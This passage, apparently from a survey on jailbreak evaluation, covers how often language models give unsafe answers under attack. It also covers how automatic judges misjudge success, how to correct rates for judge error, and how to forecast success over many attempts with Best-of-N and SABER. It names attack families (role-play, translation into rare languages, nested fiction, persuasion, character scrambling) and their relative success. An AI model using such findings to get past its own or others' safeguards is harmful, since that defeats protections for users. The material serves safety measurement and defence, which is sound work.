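Across all models, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack. The average rise was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so the average change for the five larger ones was near zero. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the form of the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered prompts. The judge may also have misread some disguised answers. The results do not show which explanation is right, and the judge makes enough errors that Maple, Yucel and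 colleagues warn against treating any of the rates as precise.

The rate of unsafe answers varied widely with the type of attack. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules, and both categories of perturbation ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%, only slightly above the 11.08% without any attack. For the same models, a benchmark of role-play alone would have shown a gap of about 25 points between the rates with and without an attack, and a benchmark of the four weaker categories would have shown a gap of 1 to 4 points.

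The weights on the hazards affect the rate under attack much less, since it stayed between 14.78% and 22.66% for all eleven hazards. They affect the gap more, because the baselines vary widely between hazards.

| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
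| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Under attack, the models gave unsafe answers about equally often on violent crime and on sexual content, yet the gaps differ by almost 18 points. The gap measures how much the attacks added to the baseline rate, so a reader who wants to know how often a model fails also needs the rate under attack. Each hazard's baseline comes from only 192 answers (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

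The baselines also depend on how the team chose the requests. It started with about 12,000 candidates and kept those that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve models. It favoured the ones that most models had handled safely, and two reviewers picked short, direct requests from these. This process suits a test of jailbreaks because it selects requests that models usually refuse but sometimes answer. The 11.08% therefore applies to these 264 requests and is weak evidence about harmful requests in general.

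To compare models, the benchmark divides each model's unsafe rate under attack by that of a fixed reference model and turns the ratio into a grade. The grade then depends less on the attack distribution, provided that a stronger set of attacks raises every model's rate by the same factor. That may not hold for encoded requests, which a weak model may answer harmlessly only because it cannot decode them. Giving encoding attacks more weight could then make weak models look safer relative to strong ones.

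Comparing results over time is even harder. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, from October 2025, the average gap for text models was 19.8 points. The models, base requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions, so the fall to 7.57 is not direct evidence that models have become safer.

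## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and correcting for judge error

A program scores an image classifier by comparing the predicted label with the correct label stored with the image. This takes very little computation, and every program gets the same result. A language model's answer has no stored correct answer to be compared with, so the tester has to decide whether, for example, a partial refusal counts as a successful attack. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that no definition of harm is valid for everyone, so a test can only show whether a model departs from what its developer intended.

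People can decide whether an attack succeeded, but some tests produce millions of answers. Testers therefore rely on automatic judges, and the judges' mistakes affect the measured attack success rate (ASR).

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches an answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It can count failed attacks as successes and successful attacks as failures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Of 50 final answers from the model Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. In the other direction, Chouldechova and colleagues cite a persuasion attack that scored 0% on every model under phrase matching and up to 43% on GPT models under a different judge.

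A trained classifier is a model tuned only to decide whether an attack succeeded. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, is a version of Llama 2 13B. It reads a description of the harmful behaviour and the answer, then returns yes or no.

StrongREJECT uses a graded rubric. A general-purpose language model reads the request and the answer, then decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, 0 if not), how specific it is (*s*, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (*c*, from 1 to 5). The score is

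$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. Two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, which does not pass. Under the rubric, the judge must treat an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, which should catch the translated requests. The judge must also choose the higher rating when unsure, which biases it toward finding successes.

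Human reviewers need a written standard too. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) graded how far the model complied, and counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. Under a standard based on practical usefulness, the same code would not count as harmful. People who share a standard agree fairly well but not perfectly. Three annotators of one common data set reached an agreement coefficient of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that human raters agreed more than expected, and that the language-model judges tended to call safe answers unsafe.

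### How well automatic judges agree with people

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. On the first set, 400 answers that include refusals, JADES matched the human verdict most often, at 92.3%, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT's rubric and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier. JADES splits the request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each. Its designers also built the first set, but JADES was the best judge on the second set too.

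The second set has 330 answers and no refusals, and people judged 73 of them successful. The JailbreakBench judge, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but a program that labelled every answer a failure would be right 77.9% of the time. The published scores imply that the judge found 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged 30 of the 257 failures. Its ASR would be 25.8%, compared with 22.1% from the human labels. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so an ASR can look accurate even when the judge gets many individual answers wrong.

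A judge's performance also depends on the model it uses. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) scored judges by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are real successes with the share of real successes that the judge flags. On StrongREJECT's human-labelled answers, a plain language-model judge scored between 0.07 and 0.58, depending on the model, while the paper's method scored 0.61 to 0.69. On HarmBench's answers, the paper's method scored 0.54 to 0.79, and matching refusal phrases scored 0.74.

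*A Coin Flip for Safety*, which attacked four open models and collected 6,642 human labels, found that judges did much worse. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, they were right only slightly more than half the time. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of the time on another's.

These results apply to an unusually hard sample. To save effort, the researchers had people label only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged, and people rated 1,437 of these as harmful (22%, not the 78% given in the paper). The sample leaves out every answer the judge passed as safe, including all the refusals it recognised. The near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well judges do across all answers, but it suggests that a second judge adds little when it reviews the first one's positives. Judges also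 tend to fail on the same answers. Where all the other judges were wrong, the remaining one was right only 17 to 30% of the time, so a majority vote would not have helped.

### One hundred answers to the same request

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, shows how much the choice of judge can change a result. The researchers took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common collection, and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default. Under phrase matching, a request counted as a success if any of its 100 answers lacked a refusal phrase. The trained classifier judged the answer that a separate scoring model picked as most promising. In the strictest test, Qwen3-30B applied StrongREJECT's rubric.

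| Judge | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric | 0% | 50% |
| Informal check by one author | not done | about 42% |

The 100% shows only that every request got at least one answer without a listed phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 50% is more believable because the author read the answers and largely agreed with it, but the author's criteria were subjective, and nobody measured the Qwen3 judge's error rates on these answers. Even so, the single-answer test, which gave 0%, clearly missed some successful attacks.

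The same study ran eight attacks on three models. The table shows four of them, each averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested science-fiction stories | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation is the most successful of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the least successful under the rubric. The classifier is stricter than the rubric on stories and persuasion and more lenient on the other two, so no simple adjustment converts one column into another. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it may have favoured those attacks when it acted as judge. These answers have no human labels, so the table cannot show which differences are errors and which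 come from different definitions of success.

### The rate a judge will report

Suppose the tester has settled on a definition of success, as the probabilistic threat model requires. Let α be the true success probability when the attacker makes one attempt per request. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it flags. Every flagged answer is either a real success or a failure, so the expected ASR is the sum of the two cases:

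$$p=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If the true success rate α is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, then 1,000 of 100,000 answers are real successes, and the judge flags 900 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 failures. That makes 2,880 flagged answers, so the reported ASR is 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate, even though the judge classifies about 98% of the answers correctly.

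The same judge does well when successes are common:

| True rate α | Reported rate *p* | Share of flagged answers that are real successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 98% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.88% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.4% |

This judge overstates the rate when α is below 16.7% and understates it when α is above 16.7%. As α approaches zero, the reported rate approaches the FPR. If a developer made a model ten times safer by cutting α from 0.1% to 0.01%, the reported ASR would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

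Beyer and colleagues discuss the view that researchers can tolerate judge error because language is ambiguous, judges keep improving, and image generation advanced quickly even though its metrics were criticised. This is a fair defence of using judges to detect large improvements, but it doesn't support a claim that a model fails once in 10,000 attempts.

### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for α gives

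$$\alpha=\frac{p-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

In the example, the formula gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true value of α. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The tester has people label a sample of answers, compares the labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate the TPR and FPR, and puts the estimates into the formula. The TPR must be above the FPR, because if the two are equal, the judge flags successes and failures at the same rate and its verdicts carry no information about α.

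The correction becomes unstable as the two rates approach each other, because the formula divides every error in the numerator by their difference. With a difference of 0.88, an error of one percentage point in *p* changes the result by 1.1 points. With a difference of 0.1, it changes the result by 10 points. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

$$\frac{1}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}\right],$$

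where *n* is the number of answers judged, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of failures and successes that people labelled.

The middle term makes the corrected rate imprecise when successes are rare, even with a good judge. If people label 500 failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is at least 0.7 percentage points, however many answers the judge reads, while the true rate in the example is only 1%. If the FPR estimated from the sample were 3%, the corrected rate would be negative, and if it were 1%, the corrected rate would be 2.1%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 25,000 labelled failures.

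When successes are rare, it is often less work to have people read every answer the judge flags. In the example, they would read 2,880 answers and confirm 900 successes, which gives a rate of 0.9%. This is slightly too low because the judge missed 100 successes. Those are hard to find among the 97,120 unflagged answers, since a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* makes a similar correction by multiplying the ASR by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed. With one answer per request, this equals TPR × α, so it removes the false positives but not the misses. The study could not have corrected for misses, because nobody labelled the answers that its first judge had marked as safe.

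*Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) offers another option when the only question is whether the failure rate is below a limit. It compares the judge's raw results with a threshold that allows for the judge's error rates and the uncertainty in measuring them.

### False positives over many attempts

Many attacks try each request repeatedly and count it as broken if the judge flags any of the answers. Each failed attempt then gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If its false-positive rate is *f* and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false success in *K* attempts is

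$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

For *f* = 1% and *K* = 50, this is 39.5%, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on about two in five requests. With 100 attempts, an *f* of only 0.7% is enough to produce an ASR of 50%, which is the ASR measured for Llama 2 7B with the Qwen3 judge. The author's manual reading is the main reason to think that most of those successes were real.

A judge's mistakes on the same request are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose the judge reports false successes half the time on 2% of requests and never on the rest. Its average false-positive rate is still 1%, but 50 attempts per request would produce false successes on only 2% of requests. To learn how fast false positives accumulate, a tester has to label several answers to the same request, because the average rate can be the same whether errors are independent or concentrated on a few requests.

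*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of the problem in Best-of-N, an attack that randomly perturbs the prompt at each attempt and was given up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer independently has a 30% chance of being a real success, ten of them have a 97% chance of including at least one.

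An attack can also exploit the judge more directly by using its score to guide the search. One variant of GCG does this, so it may find harmless answers that the judge scores as harmful. For the attacks that researchers tracked, human ratings of harm did not rise consistently as the search went on. Using a different judge for the final score reduces this risk only if the two judges make different mistakes.

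### Error rates that differ between models and attacks

If a judge had the same error rates everywhere, its mistakes would shrink the differences between models without changing their order. In practice the rates vary. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge nevertheless reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. The following rates produce these figures:

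| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

If a judge's errors are mostly missed successes on model A and mostly failed attacks counted as successes on model B, it will underestimate A's attack success rate (ASR) and overestimate B's. The two ASRs are therefore not comparable, even if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers.

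Correcting both models with error rates measured on only one makes the comparison worse. With model A's rates, A's result is correctly restored to 50%, but B's becomes (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, so the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. Lee and colleagues showed that error rates measured on one set of answers remain valid for another if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is truly a success. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used exam questions to test what happens when that condition fails. On biology questions, one judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.38 for one model's answers and by only 0.09 for another's, and a comparison based on shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the difference between TPR and FPR separately for each model before trusting any shared correction.

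Jailbreak research offers several reasons to expect such variation. Chouldechova and colleagues note that two kinds of judge often misread a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite a study in which Claude Haiku had an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. Attacks that append gibberish may produce garbled answers, which some judges count as successes. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with a StrongREJECT judge on 5.27 million answers. The gap between the two judges' results varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, including models derived from the same original.

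Beyer and colleagues propose that researchers check about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. A sample of that size would expose a very inaccurate judge, but it is too small to correct a low ASR for the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly marks 2 of 100 failed attacks as successes, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

### Requests that are not really harmful

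All of these corrections assume that fulfilling a base request is harmful. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are harmless, and the model answers all 20 of them and 4 of the 80 harmful ones. A judge that checks only for compliance would give an ASR of 24%, although the rate on harmful requests is 5%. Human labellers who follow the same instructions would agree with the judge, so measuring its TPR and FPR against their labels would not reveal the problem.

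Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten political requests that show how this happens, and found only one clearly in breach of OpenAI's policy. Most begin with "Can you", so they ask what the model can do and leave out the details it would need to do it. One asks whether it can generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could and asked for more information, apparently assuming that the user meant a marketing campaign. Another asks for persuasive scripts for calling voters, and Llama 3 produced a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. OpenAI's policy prohibited campaign materials aimed at specific demographics, and the template was not aimed at any. The one request that clearly breached the policy asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

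AdvBench has similar weaknesses. Beyer and colleagues note that it includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, and they recommend keeping only requests that most developers would want refused. The 50 requests in the October 2026 study came from a subset meant to exclude near-duplicates. Even so, three of them are about hacking government databases and three are about making bombs, so a model with one weakness in either area could fail three times.

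A tester can also drop the requests that are hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides a reduced set of 41 requests on which average judge accuracy rises to 70%. The ASR on that set is easier to trust, but it applies to a different distribution of goals, with less of the subtle harm that is hard to judge. Chouldechova and colleagues note a related flaw in comparisons between kinds of harm, which is that nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A higher ASR for hate speech than for violent crime may only show that the hate speech requests were milder.

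## Estimating success over repeated attempts and comparing results

If a chatbot refuses a request, a person can ask again, and a program can ask thousands of times. Some testers account for this by reporting the attack success rate at *N* attempts (ASR@N), which is the share of base requests on which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is the ordinary one-attempt rate. ASR@N never falls as *N* grows, so a figure of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing *N*. Two models with the same ASR@1 can also have very different ASR@100.

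### From one request to many

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the other attempts. All *N* attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If *p* is 1%, this chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 98% after 392.

Putting a model's average success rate into this formula gives the wrong answer when some requests are harder than others. For example, a model that complies with each request 12% of the time has the same ASR@1 as one that always complies with 12 requests in 100 and never with the rest, but the first has an ASR@10 of 72% and the second has an ASR@10 of only 12%.

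The correct calculation applies the formula to each request and then averages:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1-\mathbb{E}_{P}\bigl[(1-p(P))^N\bigr].$$

Computing ASR@N from the average *p* overstates it for two or more attempts, unless every request is equally hard. The attacker soon breaks the easy requests, and further attempts at those add nothing, while the hard ones take many more attempts than a request with the average *p* would.

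*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt targets a freshly drawn request, all attempts have the same chance of success, so putting the average into the simple formula gives the probability that at least one gets through. This probability depends heavily on the easiest requests, which is why forecasts for very large numbers of queries extrapolate from the most vulnerable prompts. A developer needs it to estimate whether any of 100 users will succeed once, but needs ASR@N to estimate how many of their goals a persistent attacker will reach.

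Estimating ASR@N is straightforward if the tester has made at least *N* attempts at each request. If *k* of *n* attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that *N* of them, picked at random, include a success is

$$1-\binom{n-k}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}.$$

For 5 successes in 100 attempts and *N* = 10, this is 41.6%. The average over requests estimates ASR@10.

To estimate the chance of success over more than *n* attempts, a tester might insert each request's observed rate, *k*/*n*, into the simple formula. This usually gives too low a figure. If a request's true *p* is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the tester would then predict that no attempt will ever succeed. Averaged over possible samples of 100 attempts, this method predicts a 39% chance of success within 1,000 attempts, when the true chance is 99%.

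### The power law in Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) shows how much repeated attempts can achieve. The researchers' program randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and alters characters in a harmful request, then sends the result to the target. It repeats this with new random changes until a grading model flags an answer as harmful or the attempts run out. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked the flagged answers by hand.

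A single unaltered attempt succeeded on 0.6% of the requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With altered prompts, the success rate was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. For GPT-4o it was 89% at 10,000. Developers have since replaced these models several times over, so the percentages are of historical interest, but researchers still debate the shape of the curve. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly followed a power law:

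$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)=aN^{-b}.$$

On a graph with logarithmic scales, −log(ASR) then falls along a straight line. The two Claude figures give a *b* of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by about 0.53. The line through both figures gives an ASR of 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88% at 100,000.

To test how well the law forecasts success, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the result at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

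For some models, the curve flattened at large *N* because of the test procedure. The program stopped at the first answer that the grader flagged. If a person later decided that the flag was wrong, the request counted as unbroken, although more attempts might have broken it. To measure success at large *N*, a tester has to let the attack continue after a false positive.

### The SABER method

For a single request, the chance that all *N* attempts fail shrinks exponentially with *N*, much faster than a power law. The power law comes from averaging over requests of different difficulty. As *N* grows, the requests that remain unbroken are increasingly the hard ones, so the average chance of failure falls more slowly.

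Feng and colleagues turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that the per-request success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with density proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}.$$

The mean of *p* is α/(α + β). The value of α determines how many requests have a *p* close to zero. When α is below 1, the density rises steeply as *p* approaches zero, so many requests are very hard.

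The method runs as follows:

1. Make *n* attempts at each of *K* requests, and count the successes $k_i$ for each request.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most likely, by maximising
$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{B(\alpha+k_i,\;\beta+n-k_i)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$
where *B* is the Beta function, a standard integral available in statistical software.
3. Use the fitted curve to calculate ASR@N for the larger *N*.

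Step 2 fits a Beta-binomial distribution to the counts, rather than treating *k*/*n* as the true *p*. Seeing no successes in 100 attempts is therefore evidence that a request's *p* is small, but not that it is zero.

For step 3, averaging $(1-p)^N$ over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive *N* attempts:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

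Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *N*, the second factor is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

This nearly matches the law that Hughes and colleagues observed, because −log(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR when ASR is near 1. The two laws differ at low success rates.

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4, which do not describe any particular model. The table compares the resulting ASR@N with the ASR@N for a set of requests that each have the average *p*.

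| Attempts | Requests differ, exact formula | Requests differ, large-*N* law | All requests equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | not usable | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 89.3% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 95.8% | over 99.99% |

After 100 attempts, about a quarter of the requests are still unbroken. If all requests were equally difficult, fewer than one in 10,000 would be. The large-*N* law underestimates the success rate by 8 percentage points at 10 attempts but is nearly exact from 100 onwards. For small *N*, Feng and colleagues replace *N* in the law with $N+\beta+(\alpha-1)/2$, which gives the correct success rate of 40.7% at 10 attempts.

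Under the law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by $10^{\alpha}$, which is about 2.5 in this example. A small α therefore means slow growth. (At one point Feng and colleagues write the opposite, which contradicts their formula.)

The version of SABER that performed best in most of their tests uses the fit only for the rate of growth. It starts from the success rate measured at *n* attempts and extends it:

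$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

If 100 attempts break 73.6% of the requests and the fitted α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.264\times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 89.5%. This anchored estimator doesn't need β, and it starts from the correct success rate even if the Beta distribution fits only roughly.

### How well the forecasts hold

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. The first attack makes random text changes like those of Hughes and colleagues. The other two are ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes, and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests using various strategies. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then tried to predict it from random samples of 100.

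| Attack and target | Judge | Measured ASR@1000 | Forecast from observed rates | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text changes, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text changes, GPT-4.1-mini | Language model | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text changes, Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
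| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

Over all twelve combinations, SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut that inserts the observed rates, and SABER takes very little extra work. But the average includes a few combinations where the true rate was 98% or more, which are easy to predict. SABER's forecast was also too low in nine of the twelve cases, by as much as 6 points, and underestimating is the worse error in a safety test.

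The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break a given share of the requests. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that the random text changes would need 466 attempts to break 95% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B. The true number was 484. For Jailbreak-R1 on the same model, it predicted 382, and the true number was 320. An attempt count may be easier to interpret than a percentage, since a reader can compare it with the number of attempts that a service would notice and block.

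A tester with a fixed number of attempts has to choose between testing more requests and making more attempts at each. In simulations with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. HarmBench has only 159 suitable requests, so a tester who uses it and can make thousands of attempts should include all 159 and make more attempts at each.

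The forecast depends on the Beta assumption, which statistical checks supported for nine of the twelve combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the other three results to borderline statistics or to an unusually large number of requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. A Beta distribution also implies that every request breaks eventually. If a filter blocks a share π of requests every time, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π, and the law becomes

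$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx(1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}\right).$$

A hundred attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average. Over a million attempts, the second request would succeed about 100 times.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. Biroli attacked open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with up to 400 harmful requests each, mostly by adding random noise to the models' input vectors. If the law held, a log-log plot of the share of requests that had not yet succeeded against the number of attempts would settle into a straight line, with the exponent as its steepness. Instead, the steepness kept rising, from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli proposes a log-normal distribution of difficulty, which has fewer extremely hard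 requests than a Beta distribution and so predicts that attacks eventually succeed faster.

Biroli fitted log-normal and Beta distributions to 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta forecasts were off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. The difference matters less for modest extrapolations. When 5% of requests remain unbroken, an error by a factor of two changes ASR@N by only a few percentage points, and Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten, compared with Biroli's hundred. But a log-normal distribution would explain why Feng and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too low.

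The main results of Biroli's study reflect what a judge flags more than actual harm. People checked a sample of one model's answers and found that only 14% of the main judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. The log-normal forecasts were still the better ones when that classifier was the judge.

Biroli also explains why other researchers had seen the power law give way to exponential growth at large *N*. A test set has a limited number of requests, so once the attack has broken nearly all of them, the curve describes only the hardest one, and the probability that a single request survives falls exponentially with *N*. With 159 requests, a success rate between 99.4% and 100% means that fewer than one request remains unbroken on average.

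### Attempts that are not independent

SABER assumes that every attempt at a request is an independent draw with the same success probability *p*. This assumption suits an attack that makes fresh random changes each time, but not PAIR, which revises its prompt based on the target's earlier answers, so its tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than its first.

Attempts can also be too similar, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their own experiments for *Depth, Not Breadth*. One of their attacks always turned a request into the same encoded prompt, and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The hundred attempts were in effect one attempt repeated, with small differences caused by how the serving software batches requests, so calling the result ASR@100 would have been wrong. They reran everything at temperature 1. They recommend that testers divide the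 number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. In their corrected tests, the median of this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio need not mean a mistake, since a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

Even when all the answers differ, it matters where the variation comes from. An attacker can write *N* altered prompts and sample *M* answers to each. With $q(P,a)$ as the elicitation probability of request *P* under altered prompt *a*, Biroli gives the success rate as

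$$\mathrm{ASR@}(N,M)=1-\mathbb{E}_{P}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[(1-q(P,a))^{M}\bigr]\bigr)^{N}\Bigr].$$

If one altered prompt in 50 works half the time and the others never work, the average chance of success is 1%. An attacker who tries 100 prompts chosen at random, once each, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who chooses one prompt at random and tries it 100 times would have a 2% chance. Real prompts are less extreme, but Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt that had succeeded once succeeded again only about 20% of the time. Success in their experiments therefore depended on luck in sampling the answer as well as on the choice of prompt.

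Feng and colleagues treat the judge as part of each attempt, so SABER forecasts success as scored by the judge, including the false positives that accumulate over many attempts.

### Rankings that depend on the number of attempts

Attack A may be better than attack B at one attempt and worse at 100. Feng and colleagues found a reversal like this on GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate at one attempt, but random text changes had the higher rate by 15 attempts. The figures below for 1 and 15 attempts are calculated from the fitted distributions, and those for 1,000 are measured.

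| Attack | α | β | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 52% | 75% |
| Random text changes | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 56% | 93% |

ADV-LLM succeeds almost every time on some requests and almost never on many others. Random text changes rarely have a high chance of success on any one attempt, but they have at least a small chance on most requests. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on how many attempts the target's owner would allow before blocking the account.

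The same thing happens with defences. On the model Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE, which asks the model to assess each request before answering it, with a separate classifier that screens requests. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%, so SAGE let through about one twentieth as many. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker had broken 12 of 100 requests under SAGE and 10 under the classifier. If all requests had been equally hard to break, the attacker would have broken 99 under the classifier. The classifier's failures must therefore have been concentrated on a few requests, while SAGE had fewer failures across a similar number of requests. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show that the classifier is better, but judging by the one-attempt rates alone, SAGE would have seemed much better.

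### Comparing a single answer with the best of 392

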